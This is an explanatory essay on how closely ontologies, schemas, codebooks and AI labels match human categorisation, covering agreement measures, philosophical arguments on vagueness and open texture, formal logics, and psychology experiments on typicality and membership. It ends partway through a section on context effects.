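# How faithfully machine-encoded categories and ontologies match the way people use categories

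## What it means for a machine category to match human use

A category is a grouping of things treated as the same kind, such as "vehicle" or "bone infection". People learn most of their categories along with their language and apply them without consulting a written rule. Computer systems also use categories: a hospital database has a field for the type of infection, a driving system learns from images in which annotators have marked the cars, and a language model may sort documents by a written definition. These categories are usually named with everyday words, so a person who reads "vehicle" in the output will tend to take it in the everyday sense. Whether that is safe depends on how closely the machine category matches the everyday one.

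The fidelity of an encoded category is the degree to which it sorts cases as a stated group of people would for a stated purpose. Both the group and the purpose must be stated, because a traffic engineer and a six-year-old may disagree about whether a ride-on toy is a vehicle, and the engineer may classify it differently on an accident form than when tidying the garage.

### "Vehicle" in three machine formats

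An ontology is a formal, machine-readable account of the classes in a domain, their relations and the rules that apply to them. The National Academies' *Understanding Ontologies* (2022) adopts the computer scientist Thomas Gruber's wording, a "formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization", and explains that terms typically have two definitions, one written for people to read and one made of axioms (logical statements) that constrain what a computer may infer. The National Academies committee placed systems on a continuum from plain lists of terms, through hierarchies of classes and subclasses, to full logic.

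In the Common Core Ontologies, a general-purpose suite, a Vehicle is a Material Artifact designed to move material things from one place to another by conveying them. Material Artifact is the parent class, so a program can infer that anything recorded as a Vehicle is also a Material Artifact. A bicycle clearly fits the definition of Vehicle, and on a plain reading an elevator does too.

ETSI's *Definition in SAREF4AUTO v2.1.1 ontology document*, part of a European standard for the automotive domain, has a narrower class. It defines a vehicle as a self-propelled transport device, along with any attachments, that is a legal user of the transportation network, and makes it a subclass of TrafficParticipant. This excludes elevators and seems to exclude pedal bicycles. Version 1.1.1 had no such condition and listed two-wheelers among the types of vehicle. The newer version also makes Trailer a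 subclass of Vehicle, although a trailer does not propel itself and the text definition mentions trailers only as attachments. The wording and the hierarchy therefore fit together badly, regardless of how the public uses the word.

A typed schema is a data format that requires each item to have a declared type and each field to hold permitted values. One example is GBFS, the General Bikeshare Feed Specification, which bike- and scooter-share operators use to publish what they have for rent. In version 3.0, every vehicle type must have a "form factor", and the field accepts seven values: bicycle, cargo bicycle, car, moped, standing scooter, seated scooter and other. This list mostly takes the place of the definitions in an ontology. A few values have a short explanation (a seated scooter is a kick scooter with a seat, "not to be confused with moped"), but for the rest the reader must already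 know the word. An operator can list an electric skateboard only as "other". If an operator publishes no file of vehicle types, software that reads the feed must assume that every vehicle in it is a non-motorised bicycle.

A codebook is a list of category labels with written definitions that human or machine annotators are told to follow. One example is the American National Standards Institute's *Manual on Classification of Motor Vehicle Traffic Accidents* (ANSI, 2007), which exists to make accident statistics comparable between states and localities. This was the seventh edition, and an eighth followed, titled *Manual on Classification of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (ANSI, 2017). In the seventh edition's table of definitions, each entry has a description, inclusions and exclusions. For example, the table defines an injury as bodily harm to a person but excludes the effects of diseases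 such as stroke or heart attack. The vehicle entries name awkward cases, including golf carts, go-carts, minibikes, "pocket" motorcycles and mopeds, so coders can look them up.

Labels for training AI may not include a general "vehicle" category. The driverless-car company Waymo uses 28 labels for one of its video datasets, including Car, Bus, Truck, Trailer, Motorcycle, Bicycle and Cyclist. Anyone counting vehicles with these labels has to decide whether to include bicycles.

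### Extension, typicality and graded membership

The extension of a category is the set of things it covers. The two ontology classes above share a name but have different extensions. Both extensions are still meant to have sharp boundaries, so that any given thing either satisfies the definition or doesn't.

Everyday categories often lack a sharp boundary. The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) uses "vehicle" as an example. A car is clearly a vehicle, but people disagree about whether an elevator is, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions. Graded membership means belonging to a category to a degree, and researchers often measure it by the share of people who say that an item belongs. This measure is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty within each person. A share of 60% can mean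 that six people in ten are sure the item belongs and four are sure it doesn't, or that everybody is wavering.

Typicality is how good an example of a category people judge something to be, and it can vary even among full members of the category. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) uses the standard example of robins and penguins. Almost everyone agrees that both are birds, so both have a membership of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most English speakers find the robin more typical.

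Osherson and Smith argued in 1997 that typicality and membership reflect different mental processes. Hampton answers that both could depend on one quantity, an item's similarity to the category's prototype (roughly, its central example). As similarity increases, typicality climbs steadily, while membership stays at 0, rises through a borderline region and then levels off at 1. Exam marks can similarly yield both a ranking and a pass or fail. Hampton's model gave a good first approximation to judgments of 482 items in 17 categories. Even if he is right, the two measures carry different information. Typicality ratings can distinguish a robin from a penguin, which membership cannot do because both are birds, but the ratings alone do not show where people draw the category's boundary.

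Some datasets deliberately combine typicality and membership in one rating. In *HyperLex*, Vulić, Gerz and colleagues (2016) asked people "To what degree is X a type of Y?" for 2,616 pairs of concepts, with at least ten raters per pair. Combining the two kept the task simple for non-experts, but a middling score could mean either that X is an atypical but clear member of Y or that its membership is doubtful.

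### Three comparisons

Saying that a machine's category "matches" may mean comparing any two of three things: the written definition, how people use the word, and how the model applies it.

Comparing the formal definition with human use means checking whether the things that satisfy the definition are the things people call vehicles. This takes a definition and a survey, but no AI model. Comparing a model with the formal definition means checking whether the model follows the definition it is given when sorting cases. Comparing a model with human use means checking whether it sorts cases as people do, regardless of what definition, if any, it was given.

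A model that succeeds in one comparison can fail in another. A model that followed ETSI's wording exactly would exclude pedal bicycles and so contradict everyone who thinks a bicycle is a vehicle. Using the everyday sense instead would match those people's judgments but violate the standard.

Good scores on two comparisons still allow a wide range of scores on the third. Suppose the answers are yes or no, a definition agrees with people on 80% of cases, and a model agrees with the definition on 80% of the same cases. The model's agreement with people can then be anything from 60%, if it departs from the definition only where people don't, to 100%, if it departs exactly where people do.

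### Measures of agreement, on an invented example

A machine category could define a vehicle as anything wheeled and motorised. Real classes come close to this rule. For example, *Ground Motor Vehicle*, in an ontology from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), covers ground vehicles designed to be propelled by an engine and not to run on rails. In a hypothetical survey, a large group of people say whether each of five things is a vehicle and rate how good an example it is from 1 to 7. All the survey figures below are invented.

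| Item | Wheeled and motorised? | Share who call it a vehicle (invented) | Majority answer | Typicality, 1 to 7 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | yes | 99% | yes | 6.9 |
| Ambulance | yes | 97% | yes | 5.2 |
| Bicycle | no | 70% | yes | 4.3 |
| Skateboard | no | 30% | no | 2.5 |
| Battery-powered toy car | yes | 10% | no | 1.8 |

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two parties give the same answer. The rule and the majority agree on three of the five items (the car, the ambulance and the skateboard), or 60%.

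Some of that agreement would arise by luck, and kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Both the rule and the majority give "yes" for three items in five. Two parties answering at random at that rate would both say "yes" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both say "no" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Five items are far too few for a real estimate, but the drop from 60% to 0.17 shows that raw percentages can mislead because they ignore chance agreement. Kappa can also mislead, because when nearly every item gets the same answer, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements can lower the score sharply.

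F1 measures how well one side identifies the members of a category when the other side is treated as correct. Precision is the share of selected items that truly belong, and recall is the share of true members that were selected. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the majority is treated as correct, the rule selects three items, including two of the three true members, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. F1 does not count items that both sides leave out, such as the skateboard, which makes it useful for rare categories, where correct rejections are plentiful and easy.

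For graded answers, the usual measure is a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which compares two orderings. It is 1 when they match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. A model might score the car 0.9, the ambulance 0.8, the bicycle 0.3, the skateboard 0.2 and the toy car 0.1. This order matches the survey's, so the correlation is 1. But if the cut-off for "yes" is 0.5, the model rejects the bicycle, which most people in the survey accepted. A high rank correlation is therefore no evidence that the boundary is in the right place. As OECS points out, a classifier's decisions depend on a threshold, and the choice of threshold depends partly on the harms and benefits of each kind of answer.

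These numbers mean little without the human ceiling, which is the agreement between one group of people and another, or between two individuals. It is the most that can reasonably be asked of a machine. On the invented figures, two people picked at random would agree about the bicycle only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and about all five items 78% of the time on average. The rule agrees with a randomly picked person 61% of the time, so it is 39 points short of perfect agreement but only 17 points short of the human ceiling.

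Someone who always gave the majority answer would agree with a random person 85% of the time, which is above the 78% ceiling, because a majority vote smooths out individual quirks. A machine can exceed the ceiling in the same way without understanding any better than people do what a vehicle is. The ceiling and the machine's score therefore have to come from the same kind of comparison. In HyperLex, Vulić and colleagues found rank correlations between raters of about 0.85, so a model that reached 0.85 against individual raters would agree with them as closely as they agree with one another.

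The yes-or-no rule also loses information that no agreement score can recover. It gives the bicycle and the skateboard the same "no", though their survey results differ by 40 points. Rewriting the rule to fit the majority would raise agreement to 100% and kappa to 1, but the car and the bicycle would then get the same "yes", and the rule would not record that 30% reject the bicycle. Neither rule records the difference in typicality between the car and the ambulance.

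### Describing usage and replacing it

A low score is a fault only if the encoding was supposed to follow human usage. In *Categorization in the wild*, Glushko, Maglio and colleagues distinguish cultural categories, which people acquire through normal exposure with little explicit instruction, from institutional categories, which organisations design to serve their own goals. Organisations start from cultural categories and adapt them, often making them more precise, so that different libraries shelve a book in the same place or different doctors give a patient the same diagnosis.

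Some encodings are meant to describe how people use a word, and these fail when they depart from that use. WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, can fairly be judged this way because it was designed to replicate aspects of human semantic memory. It records "X is a type of Y" as simply true or absent. Vulić and colleagues criticise it for leaving out the gradations that their raters consistently produced. WordNet lacks detail more than it contradicts people's judgments, since the pairs it lists as type-of relations also got the highest average ratings. Anyone who wants yes-or-no answers can get them from the ratings by setting a threshold.

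Other encodings regiment usage by replacing the everyday category with one stipulated for some purpose. Suppose a tax office defines a taxable vehicle as anything wheeled and motorised. A survey in which 70% of people call a bicycle a vehicle would not count against this definition, because the office never meant to tax bicycles. According to the ANSI manual's introduction, its definitions are related, but not necessarily identical, to those in the Uniform Vehicle Code, the international classification of diseases and federal highway law, because those documents serve different purposes. A regimented category can still fail if officials cannot apply it consistently, or if it covers cases that nobody intended, as the tax office's rule would if read literally and applied to a battery-powered toy car.

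It can also mislead people who see the word without knowing the rule. Someone who reads crash statistics without seeing the codebook will assume "vehicle" has its ordinary meaning, and some legal disputes depend on the difference between that meaning and the codebook's. Ordinary meanings can also change. Glushko and colleagues note that institutional categories often influence the wider culture, as when the scientific concept of "mammal" changed the habit of classing whales as fish.

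## Why a formal definition and everyday use can differ: the theoretical arguments

### The classical view and family resemblance

The oldest theory of categories, the classical view, holds that people sort things in much the way an ontology does. *Toward an Epistemic-Logical Theory of Categorization* (Conradie, Frittella and colleagues, 2017) traces this view back to Aristotle. On this view, all members of a category share the features that define it. These features are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, so something belongs to the category exactly when it has all of them. A stock example is "bachelor", defined as "unmarried man". Smith and Medin (1981) add that, on the classical view, a concept is one summary description of a whole class rather than a collection of descriptions of particular examples.

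The view implies that categories have sharp boundaries and that every member is an equally good example, but people's judgments about elevators and penguins count against both. If the view were right, a designer who wanted an ontology to match everyday use would only need to find the right conditions.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), questioned whether the members of a category need to share any feature. He asked readers to look at board games, card games, ball games and others to see whether they had something in common, rather than assume that they did. Patience has only one player, so it involves no competition between players. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has little else in common with chess. Wittgenstein found only overlapping similarities, which he called "family resemblances"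 because build, eye colour and gait recur among relatives in the same way. He compared the concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap, even if none runs its whole length.

Wittgenstein's argument depends on a search, so it cannot rule out a defining feature that he missed. It also does not cover every term. "Even number" has clear defining conditions, and he allowed that people can choose to give "number" rigid limits.

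An ontology can also define a class as a union: a game is a competitive pastime, or a solitary puzzle, or a children's dance, and so on. Wittgenstein dismissed this kind of definition as playing with words, like saying that the overlapping of fibres runs through a whole thread. That is a fair answer to someone looking for the essence of games, but it matters less for a computer, which can sort cases by a union whether or not the members have anything in common. The union's main weakness is that it covers only the kinds its author listed, whereas people extend "game" to new activities because they resemble old ones.

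Wittgenstein thought a concept could be usable without a sharp boundary. The pace, for example, was a usable measure before anyone stipulated that it was 75 cm. He compared drawing a boundary to making a sharp picture of a blurred one. If the blurred shape is roughly rectangular, several sharp rectangles will do. If the colours merge without any outline, a circle or a heart would do as well as a rectangle, and "anything—and nothing—is right". He put the concepts of ethics and aesthetics in this second group. By that reasoning, a definition of "car" can match everyday use well, whereas a codebook entry for "good" or "beautiful" is one of many incompatible definitions that are about equally justified.

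### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that even if a word's present use is quite definite, it can be unclear whether the word applies to a case nobody has met yet. He called this open texture, and it differs from blurred edges, which affect cases people already know about. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts settle whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Nothing English speakers have said so far decides whether it is a new species or an extraordinary cat.

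More precise rules can reduce vagueness. People could agree, for instance, to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 m. They can't settle open texture this way, because they don't know in advance which cases their rules will fail to cover. Shapiro and Roberts take a more everyday example, "mother", from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. People had little trouble applying the word until technology allowed one woman to produce the ovum, another to carry the foetus and a third to raise the child.

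Many philosophers exempt natural kinds such as gold. Following Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, they hold that "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as ordinary gold, so science can settle the odd cases. Waismann had used gold as an example, imagining a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new sort of radiation. A chemist today would presumably check its atomic number. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that people also classify things for purposes other than science. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. The exemption also would not apply to cars, chairs or houses, which are not natural kinds.

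Ben-Yami (2025), who traces Waismann's idea to Wittgenstein's work, objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. There may be an answer to whether the animal next door is a cat even if we cannot rule out that it will turn out strange. The objection weakens the cat example more than the "mother" example, where everyone may know all the facts and still not know which woman to call the mother.

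A definition can still be right about every case that exists today. When a new case turns up, people can settle it by agreement, let the word acquire two senses or coin a new term such as "gestational mother". Someone has to make the same change in an ontology, and until they do, its old conditions may keep sorting the new cases in a way that nobody chose.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied a similar idea to the word "vehicle". In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and observed that "logic is silent on how to classify particulars". He then described a judge who starts from the standard case, a car,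 and defines a vehicle as something that is normally used on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. Under this definition, the judge has to ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles. Cars do have all three features, but the judge is wrong to treat them as necessary and sufficient in every context.

A longer definition would not solve the problem, for reasons Hart gives in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their own aims are unsettled for cases they haven't considered. People who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have weighed quiet against children's enjoyment of electric toy cars. A definition that happens to cover the toys decides that question "in the dark". Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, points out that Hart's argument, unlike Waismann's,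 rests on the advantages of leaving rules open, so it would still apply if words were perfectly precise.

Hart still saw a use for definitions. There can be borderline cases only if there are clear ones, and fixed rules work well where one feature nearly always outweighs the rest, as with rules against killing, or where any clear convention will do, as with which side of the road to drive on.

Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart, thought that even the core was less secure than this. He took Hart to mean that we interpret "vehicle" by identifying its extension, the things the word refers to. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's counterexample, a truck in perfect working order used as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. If he was right, a definition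 with the same extension as the everyday word could still give the wrong answer about what the rule covers.

### How an ontology represents a class

Ontologies usually rely on a description logic, a part of standard logic restricted so that programs can draw conclusions reliably and fast. OWL, a widely used ontology language, grew out of research on these logics. The philosopher Barry Smith explains in *Ontology and Information Systems* that a class in such a logic denotes a set of individuals, and a "role" such as hasChild denotes a relation between two individuals. Each individual is either in the set or outside it, even when a program lacks the information to prove which.

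"C is a subclass of D", written C ⊑ D, means that every member of C is a member of D. Subclass relations are therefore transitive. If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then every member of A is in B and therefore in C, so A ⊑ C.

An airline might have these three statements in the ontology behind its baggage system (the example is invented):

1. Wheelchair ⊑ Chair
2. Chair ⊑ Furniture
3. Furniture ⊑ ∃incurs.FreightFee (every piece of furniture incurs a freight fee)

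Suppose an ontology states that every wheelchair is a chair, that every chair is furniture, and that every passenger who brings furniture owes a freight fee. Together these statements imply that every passenger who brings a wheelchair owes the fee, although each looks harmless on its own. Turning inheritance off is hardly a practical solution, because *Benchmarking Ontologies* describes passing properties from parent to child as a large part of what makes a class hierarchy useful.

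The problem gets worse if a colleague adds that a wheelchair is a vehicle and that nothing is both a vehicle and a piece of furniture. It then follows that there are no wheelchairs. Once somebody records a real one, the ontology contradicts itself, and in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction, including that every suitcase is a wheelchair.

The premises sound true because people take "chairs are furniture" to be about ordinary chairs, while in the ontology it covers every chair. In experiments, people often accept premises like these but reject the conclusion. The designer could delete "wheelchairs are chairs", but then a search for chairs would miss them. She could instead create a class of household chairs and make only that class a subclass of Furniture. This gives the right fees, but the new class doesn't match the everyday word "chair".

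### Fuzzy membership and the pet fish

Fuzzy logic replaces yes or no with a degree. A fuzzy class C assigns each individual x a number C(x) from 0 to 1, and in the most familiar version the degree to which x is both C and D is the smaller of the two:

(C and D)(x) = min(C(x), D(x))

A subclass statement can also hold to a degree. If a wheelchair is a chair to degree 0.6 and "chairs are furniture" holds to degree 0.9, then under the minimum rule the wheelchair is furniture to at least degree 0.6. Another common rule multiplies the degrees, giving 0.54, and a third adds them and subtracts 1, giving 0.5. Under the last two rules, the conclusion gets weaker as the chain gets longer, much as one would want. The airline could charge only for items above some threshold.

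Fuzzy logic can represent borderline cases, but the designer has to choose a combining rule, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which one. The designer also needs a source for the degrees of membership, such as a survey. If 70% of people call a bicycle a vehicle and 30% say it isn't one, the minimum rule makes it "a vehicle and not a vehicle" to degree 0.3, even if nobody in the survey said both. People still build such systems. *Constructing the Self Data Atlas ontology* (2026) describes a "crisp-fuzzy" ontology for representing the quality of life of children with neurodevelopmental and learning disabilities.

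The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith raised a deeper problem in 1981. Suppose a guppy scores 0.7 as an example of a pet and 0.8 as an example of a fish. The minimum rule gives it 0.7 as a pet fish, and the other two rules give less. Yet most people would say a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or of a fish. The minimum rule is therefore wrong if the numbers stand for typicality, though it is right if they stand for membership, because whatever is a pet fish must also be a pet.

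Changing the formula for combining categories is not enough to predict which examples people find typical. A typical pet might be a dog and a typical fish a trout, but a typical pet fish is something like a goldfish. No formula can derive a goldfish from the dog and the trout alone, because people know about goldfish from seeing what others keep in tanks.

Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The red Herring and the pet fish*, use this difficulty to argue that concepts cannot be prototypes. People can understand any number of new phrases, so concepts must be compositional, meaning that the concept for a phrase depends on the concepts for its parts. Prototypes don't combine in this way. Others think the failures are relatively exotic. *Combining Prototypes*, which Edward Smith, Osherson and colleagues published in 1988, models phrases such as "red apple", where the adjective adjusts one attribute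 of the noun's prototype. They also say that a concept contains more than its prototype, so a different component could determine membership. An ontology can use that division by computing which things are pet fish from the classes Pet and Fish, but a designer who wants the best example will have to ask people.

### A typicality operator

Some description logics keep membership as yes or no and add an operator T for typical members. The logic ranks individuals from more to less normal, and T(C) is the set of members of C that no other member of C outranks. The designer can then replace "chairs are furniture" with "typical chairs are furniture":

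1. Wheelchair ⊑ Chair
2. T(Chair) ⊑ Furniture

If the baggage system records an item as a typical chair, it follows that the item is furniture. If it records an item as a wheelchair, it follows only that the item is a chair, so there is no fee. The designer can also add that typical wheelchairs are not furniture without contradiction.

This removes the unwelcome conclusion while keeping "every wheelchair is a chair" strictly true. But baggage records rarely show that a chair is typical. To use the second statement, the program has to assume that a chair is typical unless it has information to the contrary, and withdraw the conclusion if such information arrives. Answers may change as data come in, which makes them harder to audit. The ranking is also cruder than people's judgments, because T(C) separates typical members from the rest but doesn't record how typical each one is.

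The logic still doesn't let a designer derive what is typical of pet fish from what is typical of pets and what is typical of fish. She can add the statement that typical pet fish are brightly coloured without contradicting the statement that typical fish are grey, but she has to know already that typical pet fish are brightly coloured.

### Conceptual spaces

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors represents categories geometrically. In the version that Conradie and colleagues summarise, each dimension of a conceptual space stands for a basic feature such as weight, price or temperature. Objects are points in this space, and closer points represent more similar objects. A category is a convex region, so if two points belong to it, every point on the straight line between them does too. The region's centre is the prototype.

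Suppose that a space has two dimensions, weight in kilograms and top speed in km/h, and that each new item belongs with the nearest prototype. The typical bicycle is at (15, 25) and the typical moped at (75, 45). A fast electric bicycle that weighs 25 kg and reaches 45 km/h is about 22 units from the bicycle (√(10² + 20²) ≈ 22.4) and 50 units from the moped, so it counts as a bicycle. If the speed difference is multiplied by five, perhaps because an insurer is doing the sorting, the distance to the bicycle rises to about 100 while the distance to the moped stays at 50, so the same machine counts as a moped.

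A single structure thus gives a category a boundary, a measure of typicality and a way to shift with the purpose. The answer also depends on dimensions and weights that somebody has to choose, and some categories may have no suitable dimensions. Conradie and colleagues mention "things one wants one's children to inherit", which might include a gold watch, a grandfather's school report and a piece of land. These belong together because of an idea about what a family is, and they would hardly be close in any space of weight, price and colour.

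Conceptual spaces handle pet fish somewhat better. The regions for pets and fish can overlap, and the centre of the overlap may be far from both the dog and the trout. But the two prototypes don't determine where that centre is. Take two categories on a line, centred at 0 and 10. If each extends 6 units either way, they overlap from 4 to 6 and the new centre is 5. If the first extends 9 units and the second 3, they overlap from 7 to 9 and the new centre is 8. To find the best pet fish, one would need to know the full extent of both categories, and even then the centre of the overlap might not match the fish people keep.

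### Should an ontology follow usage at all?

The three repairs all aim to bring formal categories closer to the way people categorise, which ontological realists think is the wrong aim. Barry Smith argues that an ontology should describe what exists. He objects to Gruber's definition of an ontology as the specification of a "conceptualization" because conceptualisations can be bad. A conceptualisation of kinds of evil spirit, unlike one of kinds of slime mould, corresponds to nothing in the world, but an engineer who only writes down the client's conceptualisation will treat the two alike.

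The usual reply is that people can know reality only through their concepts. Smith answers with a parody by the philosopher David Stove: we can eat oysters only under the physical and chemical conditions that make eating possible, so we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves. The conclusion doesn't follow, and Smith thinks the argument about concepts has the same flaw.

*Proposed actions are no actions*, which applies realist methods to an existing ontology, quotes the principle that ontologies are "representations of the reality that is described by science". By that standard, a biological ontology should not classify whales as fish, even if most people do. Smith also recommends, as an ideal, that no category have more than one parent. Under that rule, the airline could not file wheelchairs under both chairs and vehicles, which would prevent the contradiction but not the freight fee.

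The realist case is strong for slime moulds and whales, where there is a science to consult, but much weaker for vehicles. Lord and Stevens (2010), in *Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology*, complain that realism provides no clear test of whether a category is real, and they find difficulties even within biology. PATO, an ontology of qualities that follows realist principles according to its documentation, defines red as a hue that light of roughly 630 to 750 nanometres evokes in a human observer. It uses one of several colour models. Printers use another, and a bee sees ultraviolet stripes on a petal that looks white to a person. Lord and Stevens want the ontology to state that colour has several valid models. They argue that realism discourages this because it treats colour as real and not as a model.

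Realists also tend to write definitions in the classical form. *Challenges in Realism-Based Ontology Design* gives the pattern as "a G which Ds", where G is a broader kind and D is a distinguishing feature. Waismann's and Hart's arguments can be made against such definitions. Separately, researchers have tested whether experts can apply a realist scheme consistently, using the very general classes of an upper ontology.

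The computer scientist Joseph Goguen, in *Ontology, Society, and Ontotheology*, raises a problem for ontologies of either sort. An axiom can state that all humans are mammals, he argues, but the meanings of "human" and "mammal" stay unformalised, and so do possible exceptions such as cyborgs. Similarly, if Poodle, Dog and Mammal replace Wheelchair, Chair and Furniture in the airline's ontology, the first two statements are still true and still imply that the first class falls under the third. More axioms would narrow the possible readings but introduce more terms with the same problem. People connect the class Chair to actual chairs by reading the label or the written definition and entering data accordingly, and they bring their everyday category with them.

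The documentation for Cyc, a huge database of common-sense axioms, is supposed to explain what the members of a collection have in common. Smith found that it usually relies on the reader's intuitive grasp of an ordinary word instead. He proposes studying the things themselves more carefully. Goguen wants designers to learn how people categorise and how much power a classification can have. He cites the racial categories of apartheid South Africa, under which one jazz musician was reclassified five times. A realist could fairly answer that those categories were bad, and that matching them more closely to how officials used them would not have improved them.

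## Experiments on how people apply categories

Designers who follow Goguen's advice to study how people categorise can draw on half a century of experiments. In most of them, psychologists gave students lists of words and asked whether each item belonged to a category, or how good an example of the category it was.

### Typicality ratings

In 1973, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked students to rate how well items exemplified eight categories, from 1 (very good example) to 7 (very poor). Among vehicles, "car" averaged 1.0, "boat" 2.7, "tricycle" 3.5 and "horse" 5.9. *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975) reports ratings by about 200 American students of many more items in ten categories, including vehicles, furniture, fruit and weapons. Chairs and sofas ranked highest as examples of furniture, and telephones ranked last.

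Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked people to list the attributes of items in several categories, and found that typical members share many attributes with the rest of their category and few with other categories. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, whereas the five least typical had two. The five least typical fruits had none, which is consistent with Wittgenstein's claim that no single feature is common to all games. The result doesn't prove him right, because people list only the attributes that occur to them and may omit one that all fruits share, such as growing on plants.

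Rosch reported very high agreement about typicality, with correlations above 0.9, but she was comparing the average ratings of one group with those of another. When Lawrence Barsalou compared individuals in 1987, the correlation was only about 0.5, although one person's ratings on two occasions correlated at about 0.8. Averaging hides differences between individuals, so a model could match the published averages almost perfectly without matching any single person nearly so well.

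### Odd numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, used Rosch's typicality-rating task on categories that have exact definitions. As an example of an odd number, 3 averaged 1.6 and 447 averaged 3.7, where a lower rating means a better example. Even participants who had said that a number cannot be odd to a degree gave graded ratings. People evidently rate typicality even when membership is all or nothing, so Rosch's ratings alone cannot show that "furniture" has a blurred boundary.

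Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, accepts that typicality does not determine membership for terms with well-known definitions. A typical grandmother has white hair and bakes cookies, but any mother of a parent is a grandmother. However, he argues that most everyday concepts are much harder to define, so people may still use prototypes to decide what falls under them. This is reasonable, but it needs evidence about membership, which typicality ratings do not provide.

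People sometimes misjudge whether something belongs to a category even when the category has a definition. Educated adults are more likely to accept an equilateral triangle as a triangle than a scalene one, whose sides all differ in length. They would presumably correct themselves if reminded of the definition, but nobody has a definition for most everyday categories.

### Disagreement and changes of mind

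McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, had 30 Princeton undergraduates decide whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then repeat the task a few weeks later. A separate group of 24 rated the items' typicality on a ten-point scale. The first group agreed with one another, and with their earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their minds about them.

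The odd-number objection doesn't apply to this result, because the result is based on yes-or-no answers about category membership. The second session also helps to distinguish firm disagreement from uncertainty. People changed their answers most often on the items the group disagreed about, so at least some of the disagreement came from people who were unsure.

Hampton reanalysed 482 of the items and found that 324 of them, or two-thirds, had acceptance rates between 5% and 95%. Because the experimenters chose the items, this doesn't show how often people meet borderline cases in daily life. Noba's textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts* describes an earlier experiment in which Hampton found no obvious gap between members and non-members. For example, people only just accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just rejected sponges.

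In Hampton's analysis, typicality was a good but imperfect guide to membership. It accounted for about 86% of the variation in how readily people accepted an item as belonging to a category, but there were 36 clear exceptions. People rated whales, porpoises and seals as more typical fish than their yes-or-no answers would suggest, perhaps because these animals look like fish. They accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more readily than the typicality ratings predicted. They also tended to reject stoves and refrigerators as furniture, possibly because these fit better under appliances. A machine that judged membership by typicality would make mistakes about all of these items.

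Some of the disagreement may only reflect ignorance. A student who hesitates over whether a lamprey is a fish may not know enough biology, and the category "fish" could still have a sharp boundary that experts know. This explanation is much less plausible for bookends, since the students presumably knew everything relevant about them.

### Appearance and underlying nature

Putnam and Kripke hold that underlying nature decides whether something belongs to a natural kind, but ordinary people are less consistent. In an experiment that Hampton published in 1995, participants read about an animal whose parents were zebras but which, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third said it was really a zebra, and the same proportion said that a fruit that grew on an orange tree but looked and tasted like a lemon was an orange. Some participants may have believed that diet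 or growing conditions could change a living thing's nature, so the answers don't show that they ignored it. The psychologist Barbara Malt found that people deciding whether a liquid is water consider its source and purpose as well as its chemistry.

Lance Rips reported contrary evidence in 1989. He described a creature that began life like a bird but came to look like an insect after exposure to hazardous chemicals. People judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. He also asked about a round object whose diameter was halfway between the largest quarter (the American coin) and the smallest pizza a participant could imagine. Across problems of this kind, 69% of people judged the object more similar to the less variable category (here, the quarter), but 63% placed it in the more variable one (here, pizza).

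Hampton answers that each category can have its own threshold. Something must be very like a standard quarter to count as one, whereas pizzas vary, so an object can be more similar to a quarter than to a pizza and still not count as a quarter. This explains the pizza result but not the bird result, because Rips's versions of the bird story differed only in what caused the change. Hampton criticizes the method of the bird experiment, since each participant answered all three questions about a creature and may have felt awkward giving the same answer every time. Neither side's stories are much like ordinary classification, in which an object looks like other members of its category.

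### Context and goals

In a 1973 study, the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cup-like vessels of different widths and asked what they would call them. As the vessels got wider, fewer people said "cup" and more said "bowl". This change came at a narrower width when people imagined the vessel full of mashed potato than when they imagined someone drinking coffee from it, so the same drawing could be called a cup or a bowl depending on its imagined contents. People also disagreed with each other more about atypical vessels than about typical ones.

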